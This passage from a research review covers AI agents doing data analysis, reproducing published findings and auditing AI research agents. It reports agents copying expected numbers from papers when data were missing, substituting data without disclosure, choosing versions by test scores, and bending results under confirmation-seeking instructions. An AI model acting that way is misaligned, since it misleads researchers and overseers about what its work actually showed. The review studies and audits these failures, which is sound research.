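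| *When Do LLM-Elicited Priors Help?* | Claude Opus 4.7 and two Gemini models | Expected regression coefficients | 0.96 to 0.99 |
| *Response drift across frontier large language models* | Claude and Gemini | 62 varied tasks | 0.12 |

The studies define errors differently, so the rows are only roughly comparable. Still, the correlations vary so widely that a team should measure the correlation on its own kind of task rather than assume a typical value. Even the study with the low figure in the last row found that the other models correlated with one another at 0.90.

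The correlations for regression coefficients are very high partly because the models tend to confuse the overall association between two quantities with the effect of one on the other when other variables stay constant. In the survey of pupils, a model making this error would report the full five points for an extra hour of sleep when asked how much remains after allowing for family income. When the researchers removed this error from the comparison, the correlations fell on real datasets but not in a stress test with randomised data.

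An average correlation can also hide cases that every model gets wrong. Chen tested 67 models from 21 providers on 330 mathematics problems, and all of them failed on the same 17 (5.2%). The correlations between pairs of models predicted only about 2%. Voting among these models, or picking one of their answers, cannot produce a correct answer to those problems. Seventeen is a small number, and the answer key may be wrong for some of them. But when Chen asked graduate-level science questions without answer options, as research questions usually come, every model failed on 12.7% of them.

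In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, all nine models were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, whereas nine independent judges would be expected to all be wrong on fewer than one. In about half of these errors, the models reported a contradiction where there was none. *The Digital Afterlife of Empires* (2026) reports that four models gave the same wrong answer to 172 of 3,000 yes-or-no questions about the world's writing systems.

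### The same data, different conclusions

An open-ended analysis often has no known correct answer, so researchers measure how widely the results vary. In *Same Prompt, Different Outcomes*, Cui and Alexander (2026) made 480 attempts at one task with six models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.2. The models used public records to estimate how often officials in the Canadian province of New Brunswick were reappointed, and to test whether the rate depended on the number of appointments. Ten runs with the same model, prompt and settings could give different estimates. Most runs showed no significant relationship, but a few could have led a reader to conclude that there was one. The estimates formed clusters, which the researchers trace mainly to small decisions in preparing the data, such as how to treat missing values.

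Bertran, Fogliato and Wu (2026), in *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset*, tested whether instructions can push the results in a chosen direction. They used three datasets:

- records of football referees, to test whether dark-skinned players get more red cards;
- a randomised trial of whether AI assistance makes programmers slower;
- American election surveys, to test whether people who watch more television news have policy views that fit their ideology more closely.

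Four models (Claude Sonnet 4.5, Claude Haiku 4.5 and two Qwen3 models) analysed each dataset under five personas, which are instructions about the attitude to take. One persona was neutral, one described the hypothesis as implausible and one described it as plausible. The other two told the agent to look for analyses that supported the hypothesis, one within normal practice and the other by openly trying one analysis after another. Every agent had to estimate the same quantity but chose how to clean the data and which statistical model to use.

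A separate AI auditor, which also ran on Claude Sonnet 4.5, read the trace of each run and rejected those with invented results or serious errors of method. Of 4,946 runs, 3,303 (67%) passed. Even in the runs that passed, agents disagreed about whether watching more news had a positive or a negative effect. The share of runs that supported the hypothesis was higher with the persona most eager for confirmation than with the most sceptical one, by 34 percentage points for the election surveys and 66 for the programming trial. Describing the hypothesis as plausible or implausible made much less difference, which suggests that a user's opinion of a hypothesis matters less than an instruction to find support for it.

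The auditor rejected more than half the runs under the two confirmation-seeking personas and just over a fifth of the others. The rejections narrowed the gap between personas but didn't close it. The auditor was not clearly independent, since it used Claude Sonnet, as did some of the analysts. It rejected 18% of Sonnet's runs and 48% of those by one of the Qwen models, but the figures don't show whether Sonnet did better work or the auditor missed errors it would also make. However, it rejected more than 40% of Sonnet's confirmation-seeking runs, so it didn't approve everything from its own model.

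### Forks, habits and imitation

In *When AI Analysts Disagree*, Gao and Xiao (2026) traced the disagreement to particular decision points in the analysis. Their pilot follows a finance study in which 164 human teams spent about 27 person-years testing six hypotheses about the quality of a financial market. Gao and Xiao gave 150 Claude agents (100 with Sonnet 4.6 and 50 with Opus 4.6) six such hypotheses and ten years of trading data for SPY, a fund that tracks the S&P 500 share index. The pilot cost $1,558 and took about 25 hours.

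The agents estimated how much each aspect of the market had changed per year. For trading volume, agents that counted dollars typically found an increase of 6.1% a year, while agents that counted shares found a decrease of 4.6%. Both can be right because the fund's price rose, so fewer shares could change hands for more money. The choice of measure explains 95% of the variance in the volume estimates. The middle half of these estimates spanned 10.7 percentage points overall, but at most 0.25 among agents that chose the same measure.

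The choice of measure varied by model. To measure market efficiency, 87% of the Sonnet agents used autocorrelation (how well one price change predicts the next), while every Opus agent used the variance ratio. Gao and Xiao also gave the task to 35 agents running on OpenAI's Codex models. All but one of the Codex agents counted volume in shares, compared with 60 of the 150 Claude agents, and the middle half of the Codex agents' estimates spanned only 1.7 points. A researcher who used only Codex agents would have seen near-agreement and had little reason to suspect that another defensible measure gives the opposite answer.

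The agents also made a narrower range of analytic choices than the human teams. All 150 fitted a straight trend line to the data, and none used relative changes, although 58% of the human teams did. Gao and Xiao acknowledge that this may be partly due to the instructions, which called for an average change per year.

After this first round, the agents received written reviews from other AI agents and revised their work. Although 42% of them switched to a different measure, the spread of estimates stayed almost the same, because agents moved away from the median at least as often as towards it. This doesn't necessarily mean the reviews failed, because if dollars and shares are both defensible measures, a good reviewer has no reason to push everyone towards one of them.

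Finally, each agent saw the five top-rated reports and revised again. Where agents converged on a measure, the spread within that group fell by 80% to 99%. For market efficiency, 71% of the agents that had used autocorrelation switched to the variance ratio, which the top-rated reports used. For volume, 87% of the agents that had measured it in dollars switched to shares, while 68% of those that had measured it in shares switched to dollars. A good argument for either measure would have moved agents toward that measure, so Gao and Xiao conclude that the agents were largely imitating what they saw.

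### How agents can disagree and still share a blind spot

The amount of disagreement among analysts does not measure an error they all share. Suppose a hundred agents analyse the survey of pupils and report that an extra hour of sleep goes with three to seven more points in mathematics, depending on how they treat absences and extreme scores. If none of them allows for family income, and income explains most of the difference, all hundred estimates overstate the effect of sleep.

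In the experiment with Fermi problems, a model's repeated answers to the same question scattered independently around the model's own average, with correlations between −0.01 and 0.03. But measured against the truth, the errors of two answers from the same model correlated at 0.91, because the model's average was itself wrong.

Cui and Alexander's results are similar. Their models disagreed about the reappointment rates, but where the estimates differed from a human analyst's, they were nearly always lower, though the human analyst could also have been wrong. When Cui and Alexander split the task into five scripts, Gemini 3 Flash failed at the second step in every run because it handled the file paths incorrectly, so rerunning the same model couldn't correct the mistake.

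A wide spread in the agents' results is a useful warning that the conclusion depends on the analyst's choices, but a narrow spread is weaker evidence that the conclusion is right, because the agents may all have overlooked the same option. In Gao and Xiao's pilot, the spread couldn't reflect the relative-change approach because no agent tried it. A more direct test would use simulated data with a known true effect, so that researchers could measure the spread and the shared error in the same analysis.

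### Design features: tested and proposed

The evidence for isolating agents from one another is fairly good. In test runs without sealed containers, Gao and Xiao's agents found and copied one another's outputs. The final round of the pilot also supports isolation. The agents had not converged when they first revised their work, but they did after seeing other reports. However, no comparison group revised a second time without seeing those reports. Containers also can't remove what a model remembers from training. In early runs by Bertran and colleagues, some agents recalled the published result of the football study instead of analysing the data. The researchers therefore included a trial too recent for the models to know, and reversed the direction of its hypothesis.

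**Mixing model families** has been measured most often, and the benefit varies. On Fermi problems, using a second model instead of rerunning the first lowers the correlation from 0.91 to 0.59. In Chen's mixed exam questions, the correlation was 0.53 within a model family and 0.46 across families, with almost no difference on the harder questions. Among the leading judges in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, models from different companies shared errors as much as Google's models did with one another.

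Mixing strong and weak models increases independence more. A leading model and a small open-weight one correlated at only 0.07 in that study, and adding five open-weight models to six leading ones raised the effective number of independent judges from 1.9 to 3.8. But the accuracy of the majority vote rose only from 90.0% to 91.5%, while the three strongest models alone reached 93.3%. A weak model may be more useful for raising objections for a person to examine than as an equal voter, though the study didn't test this.

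For data analysis, the main benefit of mixing models is a wider range of analytical choices. In later work on published papers, Gao and Xiao had an OpenAI model repeat their whole procedure. The two versions agreed on 66% of the analytical options they had in common. For one paper, the OpenAI model never proposed a control that the original version had used throughout, and 46% of its analyses supported the published conclusion, compared with 10% in the original version. Cui and Alexander recommend using models from at least two providers. But these studies compare separate outputs, and none follows a mixed team through a whole research project.

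**Separating duties** means that no agent checks its own work. In Gao and Xiao's later system, one agent lists the possible analyses, another decides which are valid, another writes the code, and another reviews the code and can stop the process. The reviewer caught an invalid procedure labelled as a randomisation test, and a placebo test (one that should find no effect) that the real effect had contaminated. Both would have produced plausible numbers. This reviewer had a more definite task than those in the pilot, because it compared code with a written specification. However, Gao and Xiao didn't run the system without the reviewer, so we don't know how many of these errors the other agents would have found. In *Towards a New Paradigm of Scientific Discovery with Socialized Artificial Intelligence*, Yao, Xu and colleagues (2026) propose giving agents distinct roles as a remedy for shared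 bias, but say that their own cases don't establish a general gain in reliability.

Bertran and colleagues partly tested the effect of fixing the question in advance. They specified the quantity to estimate in every run, and the agents still disagreed. When they supplied the documented method of one human team from the football study, and let agents depart from it where the agents saw good reason, the estimates clustered around that team's result. A fixed method therefore seems to reduce disagreement, at least in this case, but it can't correct an error in the method.

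**Disclosing prompts** is so far only a proposal. Bertran and colleagues want researchers to publish their exact prompts along with the code and data, and to report a range of analyses instead of a single one. The effect of the personas is a good reason to do so, but the experiment didn't test whether disclosure makes researchers more careful or helps readers notice a slanted instruction. Besides the prompt, readers need to know the number of runs, and they need the code because agents don't report every choice they make. *ForkSCOPE* (Balaji, Yeltekin and Zheng, 2026), which examined runs from the same experiment, uses the term "silent decisions" for choices that appear in an agent's code but not in its written report.

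## Experiments: can AI agents reproduce and replicate published findings?

Researchers have used published studies to test AI agents as checkers, because an agent's results can be compared with the numbers a study reports. The task is easiest when the agent receives the original code and data, harder when it receives only the data and a description of the method, and hardest when it receives only the claim and the paper it came from.

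### Running the authors' code

Somebody else's code often fails on a different computer, even when run on the original data. It may refer to a folder that exists only on the author's machine, or depend on software that has since changed.

*AI Coding Agents Can Reproduce Social Science Findings* (Alizadeh, Mosleh and colleagues, 2026) introduces SocSci-Repro-Bench, a set of 221 reproduction tasks from 54 papers in political science, sociology, psychology and communication. A typical task asks for one coefficient or a reading from a plot. The researchers ran the code by hand three times and kept only results that came out the same each time, so a wrong answer indicates an error by the agent rather than a problem with the paper. Ten tasks are impossible because data or code are missing, and the correct answer is to report this.

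The researchers tested Claude Code, running on Claude Opus 4.6, and Codex, running on GPT-5.3-Codex. Both agents worked without web search on files with titles and names removed. Over three runs, Claude Code solved an average of 93.4% of the tasks and Codex 62.1%. Claude Code solved every task for 78.0% of the papers, and Codex did so for 35.8%. Claude Code fixed the missing software and wrong file paths every time, whereas Codex produced no answer for 17.8% of the tasks.

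Memory of the published results probably doesn't explain these scores. Claude Code did slightly better on papers that appeared after its training data ended (96.2%) than on earlier ones (93.3%), and it could identify the title, authors, journal and year of only 11.1% of the papers. However, removing titles and authors lowered scores on 28 social-science papers from an older test, CORE-Bench. Both agents got every task right when they could see this information, but without it Claude Code got 88.9% and Codex 76.5%.

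These agents are much better than those of two years earlier. In 2024, the best agent solved only 19% of the hardest CORE-Bench tasks. In 2025, the Institute for Replication, a network that organises reproductions of social-science papers, reported an experiment comparing teams of researchers who worked without AI, teams who used AI as an assistant, and teams who let an AI system lead with minimal guidance. The first two groups reproduced results about equally often, and both did far better than the AI-led teams. The researchers working without AI also found the most major errors. The experiment used AI tools from 2024, so its results are weak evidence of how far today's agents can work alone. The finding about errors may hold for longer, because a person who hands over the routine work may also look less closely at the data.

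### When the agent has seen the answer

Alizadeh and colleagues repeated their test with the original paper added to the files. In a further version, they also told the agents to explore other defensible approaches and choose the results closest to the published ones.

| What the agent received | All tasks, Claude Code | All tasks, Codex | Impossible tasks, Claude Code | Impossible tasks, Codex |
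|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code and data | 93.4% | 62.1% | 100% | 100% |
| Code, data and paper | 94.5% | 65.4% | 63.3% | 90.0% |
| The same, with the instruction to match the paper | 94.1% | 74.1% | 70.0% | 60.0% |

Access to the paper helped a little with the ordinary tasks, particularly for Codex, which could use it to work out how the files fitted together. It did harm on the impossible tasks, because when the data were missing, the agents sometimes copied the expected number from the paper and returned it as their own result. This error is especially serious for a checker, because a study that nobody can reproduce then appears to have passed.

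With ten tasks and three runs, each percentage on the impossible tasks is based on thirty attempts. Claude Code failed eleven when it had the paper and nine when it also had the instruction, so the instruction did not visibly hurt its performance. Codex's failures rose from three to twelve. The exact rates could easily change with other tasks, but Kohler, Zollikofer and colleagues (2026), in *Read the Paper, Write the Code*, also found in early trials that agents often copied published results when they could see them.

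A check that can copy its answer from the original work isn't independent of it. This is easy to prevent for numerical results, because a separate program can hide them until the agent has finished. In *Artisan*, Baek and Pradel (2026) built an agent that reproduces software engineering results and guards against a related shortcut by testing whether a script calculates the numbers or only reads values that the original authors saved earlier. The agent helped to uncover 20 new errors in papers or in the accompanying code and data.

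### Rebuilding the analysis from the text

An agent that writes new code from a paper's description may avoid mistakes in the authors' code, and it tests whether the description is complete. Kohler and colleagues tried this on 48 papers in economics and political science, all of which the Institute for Replication had found fully reproducible with the original code.

A language model extracted the method from each paper and removed the numbers from its results tables. The agents received the method, the blank tables and the data, and wrote Python code to fill in the tables. Most of the original code was in Stata or R, so the agents couldn't simply recall it. Another program then compared the new numbers with the published ones, cell by cell.

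The agents usually got the direction of an effect right. Depending on the agent, 75% to 91% of the coefficients had the correct sign, though guessing "positive" every time would have scored 68%. The best agent, GPT-5.4 working in the open-source program OpenCode, put more than 80% of its coefficients within 1.96 standard errors of the published value. These rates exclude coefficients that the agents failed to produce. The best agent produced 86% of all the coefficients, so roughly 70% of the total were within 1.96 standard errors.

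Even that criterion is lenient. A standard error describes how much an estimate would vary between samples, but the agents used the same samples as the original papers, so a faithful reconstruction should give the same number. By percentage deviation, even the best results were mixed. The average deviation from the published values was within 20% for at most about 63% of papers, and within 2% for about a fifth.

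The most common source of disagreement was the paper's own description of its method. One dataset used a number for each party's supporters, but the paper didn't list which number meant which party. Claude Code guessed that 100 meant Democrats, while GPT-5.4 correctly guessed 200. In another case, the paper reported an F-statistic without specifying which of several versions it used. A language model traced these causes, and human auditors who checked a sample confirmed only 33 of 49 labels, so the share of disagreements assigned to each cause is rough. Still, the examples show that an agent can match a published number through a lucky guess, or miss it even when the agent and the paper both calculated correctly.

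An agent's results also vary by chance from one run to the next. When Kohler and colleagues ran two of the agents again on 20 papers, the results differed by more than 1.96 standard errors in 25% to 32% of the comparisons between runs. One failed reconstruction is therefore poor evidence against a paper, although several that fail in the same way deserve an explanation.

### Testing a claim on new data

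A replication starts with finding or collecting new data. *ReplicatorBench* (Nguyen, Obadage and colleagues, 2026) tests AI agents on 39 replications that human researchers had carried out for the SCORE programme. The claim met the criteria for success in only 20 of them, so the test includes claims that an agent ought to reject, which few other tests do. It divides each replication into stages with 3,128 checkpoints in all, such as identifying the sample, planning the analysis and interpreting the result.

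The agents had to search for new data in the 19 cases where suitable data were on the web. GPT-5 found at least one of the human team's sources in 12 cases and all of them in only three. Most of the links it returned were wrong. An agent might sometimes have found other data that would work equally well, but the scoring gives no credit for this.

Nguyen and colleagues supplied the new data for the later stages so that these failures would not affect the rest of the test. In the main version, where they also supplied code, GPT-5 scored 95 out of 100 for getting the analysis to run, but its verdict on the claim matched the human team's in only 30 of the 39 cases.

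| Model | Score for running the analysis | Correct verdicts out of 39 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 95.1 | 30 |
| o3 | 95.2 | 26 |
| GPT-4o | 80.5 | 24 |
| GPT-5-mini | 69.1 | 19 |

An agent that declared every replication a success would have been right 20 times. Some of the wrong verdicts came from translating the original code into Python, which made the analysis easier to run but sometimes changed the numbers. GPT-5 agreed with the human teams less often when it had to write the code itself. These models are a year or more behind the leading ones, and newer agents may well be better at both searching and judging. But these agents sometimes ran an analysis and still reached the wrong conclusion, which is a reason not to count a completed run as a successful check.

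### Running the defensible alternatives

An agent can also examine a published claim by varying the analysis of the original data. The later system by Gao and Xiao, which gives each duty to a separate agent, does this with a multiverse analysis. The separation matters because an agent that sees the results first could choose the analyses that support a particular conclusion. The procedure runs as follows:

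1. **Reproduce the result.** One agent recalculates the paper's main estimate. Nothing else starts until the numbers match.
2. **List the forks.** Another agent reads the paper, the data and the code and lists the choices the authors could have made differently. It found between 138 and 266 options per paper.
3. **Judge their validity.** A separate agent rates every option as valid, questionable or invalid. It asks whether the option makes theoretical and statistical sense and whether it duplicates another one. It also decides which significance test to use. At this point no alternative estimate exists.
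4. **Run the grid.** An agent writes a script that combines the options for the four to eight most important decisions and estimates every combination.
5. **Review the code.** Another agent compares the script with the approved list and the raw data. If it finds a serious error, the script goes back for correction before anyone reads the results.
6. **Compare with the paper.** The last agents look up what the authors wrote about the choices that matter most, and write a report using only numbers that the scripts produced.

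Gao and Xiao applied the system to ten papers from one management journal, at a median cost of $56 each. All ten passed the first step. In the table, an analysis supports the published conclusion if it gives a statistically significant effect in the same direction. Two papers have two figures because the system assessed two results in each.

| Paper | Analyses | Same direction | Supports the conclusion | Main finding |
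|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 216 | 100% | 30% | Effect about half as large without unsuitable controls |
| B | 243 | 72% | 9% | Main method sensitive, second method more robust |
| C | 176 | 95% | 3% | Direction stable, significance overstated |
| D | 192 | 99% and 40% | 78% and 7% | First result robust, second weak |
| E | 108 | 22% | 0% | Result depends on an unsuitable comparison group |
| F | 96 and 74 | 100% and 68% | 67% and 20% | Main result robust |
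| G | 110 | 95% | 17% | Significance depends on how the sample is cleaned |
| H | 180 | 77% | 0% | Verdict depends on the significance test |
| I | 168 | 64% | 10% | Effect a quarter to a third as large |
| J | 192 | 93% | 47% | Effect appears before its supposed cause |

The direction of an effect held up much better than its statistical significance, often because the original analysis had treated related observations as independent. In Paper C, whole regions received the treatment, but the paper calculated its standard errors as if smaller units had received it separately. The survey of pupils would have the same problem if four schools adopted a later start to the school day and a researcher treated their 400 pupils as 400 separate tests of it. Calculating the standard errors at the level of regions raised the p-value for Paper C's own analysis from below 0.001 to 0.15.

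Paper J shows why the percentage of supporting analyses is not the probability that a finding is true. Almost half of its analyses supported the conclusion, a respectable share compared with the other papers. But of those 91 supporting analyses, 90 also found an "effect" on the outcome before the supposed cause had occurred.

The authors said little about many of the choices that mattered most. In five of the ten papers, they explicitly assured readers about some aspect of the analysis, for example that a different choice made no difference, but their own data contradicted the assurance. Where the authors identified an important choice and argued for it, the assessment often supported their choice.

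These verdicts depend heavily on step 3. GPT-5.6 Sol, the OpenAI model that repeated the procedure, reached the same overall verdict on six of the ten papers. Three of the four disagreements came from the choice of significance test. For Paper H, the two systems chose different tests, either of which statisticians could defend. The first system used a test based on the study's random assignment, and no analysis passed. GPT-5.6 Sol used a method closer to the paper's own, and 38% passed.

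Choosing the test in advance doesn't remove this problem, and the choice isn't always final. In Paper A, the code reviewer found that the chosen test compared the real policy date with alternative dates that were too close to it. Moving those dates further away changed the p-value for the whole set of analyses from 0.09 to 0.035. There was a good reason for the correction, but a third model rejected this kind of test for the paper altogether.

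Gao and Xiao don't present the assessments as verdicts on the original authors, and they keep the papers' identities secret to protect those authors. But the secrecy also means that outsiders can't check the assessments and the original authors can't answer them in public.

### When the checker is wrong

The largest public test of AI checkers so far took place in the summer of 2026. In *Reproducing ICML 2026*, Hugging Face and AlphaXiv, a site for discussing research papers, invited people to use coding agents to reproduce the main claims of papers from the International Conference on Machine Learning. According to a summary of the company's report by Abid, *What We Learned by Reproducing 2,200 papers from ICML*, 1,221 people and their agents examined 2,226 papers in 19 days and produced 6,816 logbooks covering 35,908 claims.

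An automated judge found at least one verified claim in 51% of the papers, which is a low bar because the average paper had 16 claims. It counted 266 papers (12%) as fully reproduced. In 23% of the papers, it found at least one claim that a team had falsified or contested. Separate teams reached conflicting results on 242 papers, so in each case at least one team must have been wrong or have tested something different. The organisers offered prizes for the best reproductions and, according to Hugging Face, read the winners' logbooks themselves.

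Dong, Zhang and Zheng (2026) report in *Author-in-the-loop Agentic Reproducibility Auditing for a Machine Learning Conference* that some authors in the project confirmed errors and corrected their papers. In another case, the organisers had to withdraw a claim that a paper's result was wrong, because the reproduction had compared two running times in different units.

The mistake about units is probably not a one-off. Kohler and colleagues informally examined the coefficients their agents had got badly wrong, and most of the errors seemed to come from units, for example where a paper reported dollars and the data file contained cents. If many agents tend to make this mistake, a second agent may confirm the first one's false accusation. The original researchers know what units they used and can settle the matter quickly.

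When most published numbers are right, a small error rate produces many false alarms. Suppose an auditor checks 1,000 published coefficients, of which 50 are wrong, and flags each one that differs from an agent's reconstruction by more than 1.96 standard errors. Kohler and colleagues' best agent missed by this much for a little under 20% of the coefficients it produced, although all the papers were reproducible. At a rate of 20%, the auditor would raise 190 false alarms on the 950 correct coefficients. Even if the agent caught all 50 real errors, 79% of the alarms would be false. A better agent would lower this share.

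This is the practical case for a right of reply, which lets authors see the evidence and answer it before anyone publishes a finding against them. Dong and colleagues tested such a procedure at STAI-X 2026, a machine-learning conference. For each figure and table in the 36 accepted papers, authors filled in a checklist stating what their code could reproduce, how long it would take and which data they couldn't share. An agent spent up to 30 minutes on each of 133 figures and tables and successfully ran code for 48.

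The system classified 68 of the other 85 as needing no action. The full experiment might, for example, need more computing time than the conference could provide, or private data that the authors had declared. The system also flagged three cases for explanation or repair where the code had run successfully, because the output was incomplete or didn't match the paper.

After human review, the conference raised 20 issues with ten author teams, mostly about missing code. All ten teams updated their code, and five also clarified what it could reproduce or how to read its output. The agent then recommended closing 15 issues. Human reviewers closed two of the other five without asking the authors for anything more. In one of these, the agent had reported a calculation as missing when it was in another file. The remaining three were closed after further discussion. In six cases, the agent confirmed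 only that the missing code had arrived, so a closed issue does not always mean that a result was reproduced.

Dong and colleagues also describe an audit at another conference, MLSys 2026, that used a similar exchange. The papers' authors fixed or explained the problems an agent had found, and the agent checked their answers. For some papers, the agent read the authors' training logs instead of repeating the training. Such logs can explain a discrepancy, but they come from the people whose work is being checked.

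Authors can also influence a check through the checklists they complete. Dong and colleagues re-audited the ten papers with issues, three times with the completed checklists and three times with blank ones. The agent asked for action in 58% of its assessments with completed checklists and 72% with blank ones. Useful explanations account for only part of the difference. For one paper, the completed checklist directed the agent to a table built from saved results, and the agent looked no further in any of the three runs. With the blank checklist, in one run the agent traced the numbers back to the code that generated the data and found a threshold that differed from the one in the paper.

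A conference could get the benefit of both by having the agent make a first check without the authors' guidance, then showing the authors the findings and having a person judge their reply. The first check would take more work, since the agent would have to make sense of the files without help. Neither conference tried this order. The authors' reply should also leave a record, because if they change the code until it gives the published number, a reader needs to see what they changed and why.

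### Where the tests stop

Most of these papers were chosen because they were reproducible. This makes agents easy to score, but it doesn't show how often they would catch a wrong result. The ten impossible tasks in SocSci-Repro-Bench test whether an agent notices missing material, which is a different skill. ReplicatorBench includes failed claims, but only 19.

The papers in the social-science tests also come from human researchers. If an AI research agent had written the original analysis, a checker running on a similar model might overlook the same unsuitable control or accept the same wrong definition. The shared errors on test questions make this plausible, and a good score on human-written papers can't rule it out. Researchers could measure this overlap by planting known errors in papers by different models and comparing which checkers find them.

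The largest gap in the tests described here is data collection. None of them required an agent to recruit participants, grow cells or operate an instrument. Nineteen of the replications behind ReplicatorBench were experiments, but human teams collected the new data and the agents only analysed it. Nguyen and colleagues leave experimental replication to future work.

Reanalysis can't replace collecting new data. The pupils listed twice in the survey file would probably distort the results of newly written code too, and of every branch of a multiverse analysis, unless somebody thought to include the handling of duplicates among the choices it varies. To survey new pupils, somebody would have to persuade schools to take part, make sure the pupils understood the questions, and notice if the sleep trackers stopped recording at midnight.

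## Experiments: can an outsider find the error in an AI system's work?

When an AI research agent runs a whole study, it may make an error in a decision that its paper never mentions, such as which of five versions of an experiment to report. *The More You Automate, the Less You See* (Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah, 2025) provoked such errors in two open-source agents and measured how often an auditor could find them.

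### Four failures and how to provoke them

The agents, Agent Laboratory and The AI Scientist-v2, worked on an invented puzzle, so neither could have seen a solution in training. They had to develop and evaluate a program that predicts whether a row of coloured shapes obeys a hidden rule, for example that the row contains exactly three triangles and its fourth shape is red.

An agent can make its method look good by testing it on easy benchmarks (standard datasets for comparing methods). Luo and colleagues gave each agent a shuffled list of 20 datasets with meaningless names and varying difficulty, and asked it to choose four. When the list included the best earlier score on each dataset, which was higher for the easy ones, The AI Scientist-v2 made 47% of its choices from the easiest of five difficulty levels, compared with 18% without the scores. Agent Laboratory ignored difficulty and picked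 the first four datasets on the list in 82% of the runs in which it made a choice.

Data leakage happens when a model is trained on information from the test data. To detect it, Luo and colleagues flipped 20% or 30% of the test labels at random, so that a model trained without those labels could score no more than about 80% or 70% on them. They found no sign that The AI Scientist-v2 or Agent Laboratory had trained on the test data. But The AI Scientist-v2 scored over 97% in four of its 20 runs, after replacing the supplied data with a subset or with data it had generated. Its papers didn't always mention this. Agent Laboratory made similar substitutions in two runs and disclosed neither.

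To test whether agents misuse metrics, the researchers invented two measures of accuracy, one giving more weight to rows with many different shapes and the other to rows with many colours. The two were equally reasonable, but wrong labels in the test data lowered one more than the other, so a biased agent would report only the higher figure. Neither agent showed this bias, but their choices were arbitrary. Agent Laboratory reported only the shape measure in all 20 runs where the instructions listed it first, even when it was the lower one. When the colour measure came first, it usually reported both. The AI Scientist-v2 reported neither measure in 16 of 40 runs and used others instead.

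The clearest failure was selection after the fact, based on test scores. Both agents try several versions of an experiment and pick one to develop or report. They should base this choice on the training data and the validation data (data for comparing versions during development), not on the test data. Luo and colleagues took five versions that ranked in the same order on all three, then reversed only the test scores. Before the reversal, The AI Scientist-v2 never chose the version with the weakest training and validation results. Afterwards, that version had the best test score, and the agent chose it in 49% of 200 trials. For Agent Laboratory, the figure rose from 1% to 10%. Dwork and colleagues' simulated analyst made the same mistake with a holdout set.

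### What an auditor finds with and without the trace

For each failure, Luo and colleagues then assembled 200 projects, half of which contained it, so guessing would be right half the time. Where the agents hadn't produced enough examples, the researchers planted some, for instance by changing the code so that the training data included the test data. An auditor running on Gemini 2.5 Flash, a small Google model from 2025, judged the projects from the paper alone and from the paper, trace and code together.

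| Failure | Accuracy, paper alone | Accuracy, paper with trace and code | Sound projects wrongly flagged, with trace and code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poorly chosen benchmarks | 57.5% | 72.5% | 42% |
| Data leakage | 45.5% | 80.0% | 22% |
| Misused metrics | 49.0% | 73.5% | 29% |
| Selection after the fact | 53.5% | 70.0% | 27% |
| All four | 51.4% | 74.0% | 30% |

With only the paper, the auditor did about as well as chance. A paper that reports the best of five versions can look identical to one that reports the only version, so a better model might not do much better. With the trace and code, the auditor caught 78% of the failures instead of 47%, but it still flagged 30% of the sound projects. If only one project in ten had a given failure, most of its flags would be false.

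The planted failures may also have been easier to find than real ones, because the researchers changed the logs to match the altered code, which gave the auditor an accurate record of each flaw. The auditor would have less evidence if an agent failed to log a step or somebody edited the log.

Some errors are hard to identify even with access to the code. *What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit* (2026) describes a test on 81 pieces of scientific code that had failed checks written by scientists. Models from two families read each piece, sixteen times in all. Seven pieces were missed in every reading in one version of the experiment, and 19 in the other. For most of the missed pieces, two raters concluded that the written description of the problem didn't make clear what the code should do. A few of the checks were themselves faulty, so some of the code that failed them may be correct. An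 auditor therefore needs a precise statement of the intended method as well as the code.

### Two systems designed for auditing

*Making AI Scientists Auditable from Evidence to Claim* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) introduces XCIENTIST, an AI research agent that links each claim to the sources, code and experiments behind it. The paper uses the term "claim drift" for an unresolved mismatch between a claim that a system presents as supported and the evidence for it. A claim can misreport its source, describe a method that differs from the code, or go beyond what the experiment showed. In one project, XCIENTIST was supposed to improve a traffic-forecasting model by adding a correction to its predictions, but the first version of the code replaced the model. Reporting the resulting score as the effect of the correction would have been claim drift. Later versions restored the original model.

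Wang and colleagues audited claims by XCIENTIST and three other agents on three computational tasks. They checked each claim against its sources, code or experiments and classified the result as supported, drifted or unverifiable. Their claim-drift rate is the share of checks classified as drifted or unverifiable. XCIENTIST had the lowest rate in all nine combinations of task and type of check, with rates from 3.6% to 16.7%, compared with 10% to 100% for the other agents.

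The name of this measure is misleading, because most of what it counts is missing evidence. Adding up the nine combinations gives these totals:

| System | Checks | Confirmed mismatches | Unverifiable | Mismatches found later among the unverifiable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| XCIENTIST | 362 | 3 (0.8%) | 26 (7.2%) | 1 |
| EvoScientist | 111 | 1 (0.9%) | 56 (50.5%) | 8 |
| InternAgent-1.5 | 111 | 6 (5.4%) | 65 (58.6%) | 10 |
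| The AI Scientist-v2 | 122 | 7 (5.7%) | 51 (41.8%) | 16 |

In the first audit, EvoScientist had about the same rate of confirmed mismatches as XCIENTIST, but the auditor couldn't verify half of its claims. The last column comes from a second review, in which OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra searched more widely for evidence on the unverifiable claims. Most of them were supported, but 34 of the 172 from the other three systems had drifted, compared with one of XCIENTIST's 26.

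*DiscoveryAgent* (Queen, Ciucă and colleagues, 2026) takes a similar approach. The system, also called DiscoveryAgent, saves a checkpoint of every action, and a separate audit agent can search the checkpoints, rerun analyses and answer a scientist's questions. The researchers tested the audit agent on 50 claims from a project that classified variable stars. They corrupted 25 of the claims to make the results look better, and repeated the test with different sets of corrupted claims.

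An auditor running on GPT-5.6 Sol achieved an F1 score of 0.965 with the full trace and 0.268 with the report alone. F1 combines the share of errors that the auditor finds with the share of its flags that are correct, and a perfect auditor scores 1. An auditor that flagged all 50 claims would have scored 0.67.

The same model did less well on traces from two other agents, even when the evidence was there. A complete record can still be hard to audit if nobody has organised it. In the trace of Kosmos, another AI research agent, a report gave the coverage of one colour band as 58.7% when the true figure was 44.3%. Only three of six audits found the error, because the dataset summary pointed to another file for the true figure instead of stating it. In the trace of a general coding agent, all three audits missed that the report had dropped a warning about using the same data to choose and evaluate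 a model. The evidence for this was scattered across several experiments.

Queen and colleagues also gave eight people an hour to find planted errors in a paper. Four had only the paper and code, and they found one error in total. The other four also had the checkpoints and the audit agent, and they found an average of 3.5 each. The groups were tiny, and the comparison can't separate the benefit of the checkpoints from that of the audit agent.

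In a more convincing case, nobody had planted the error. While examining a project on protein mutations, an audit agent traced some stored predictions to a download of the test data, which the team had told the system to avoid, and identified the round in which it happened. The team went back to the checkpoint before that round, blocked the source and repeated the later work.

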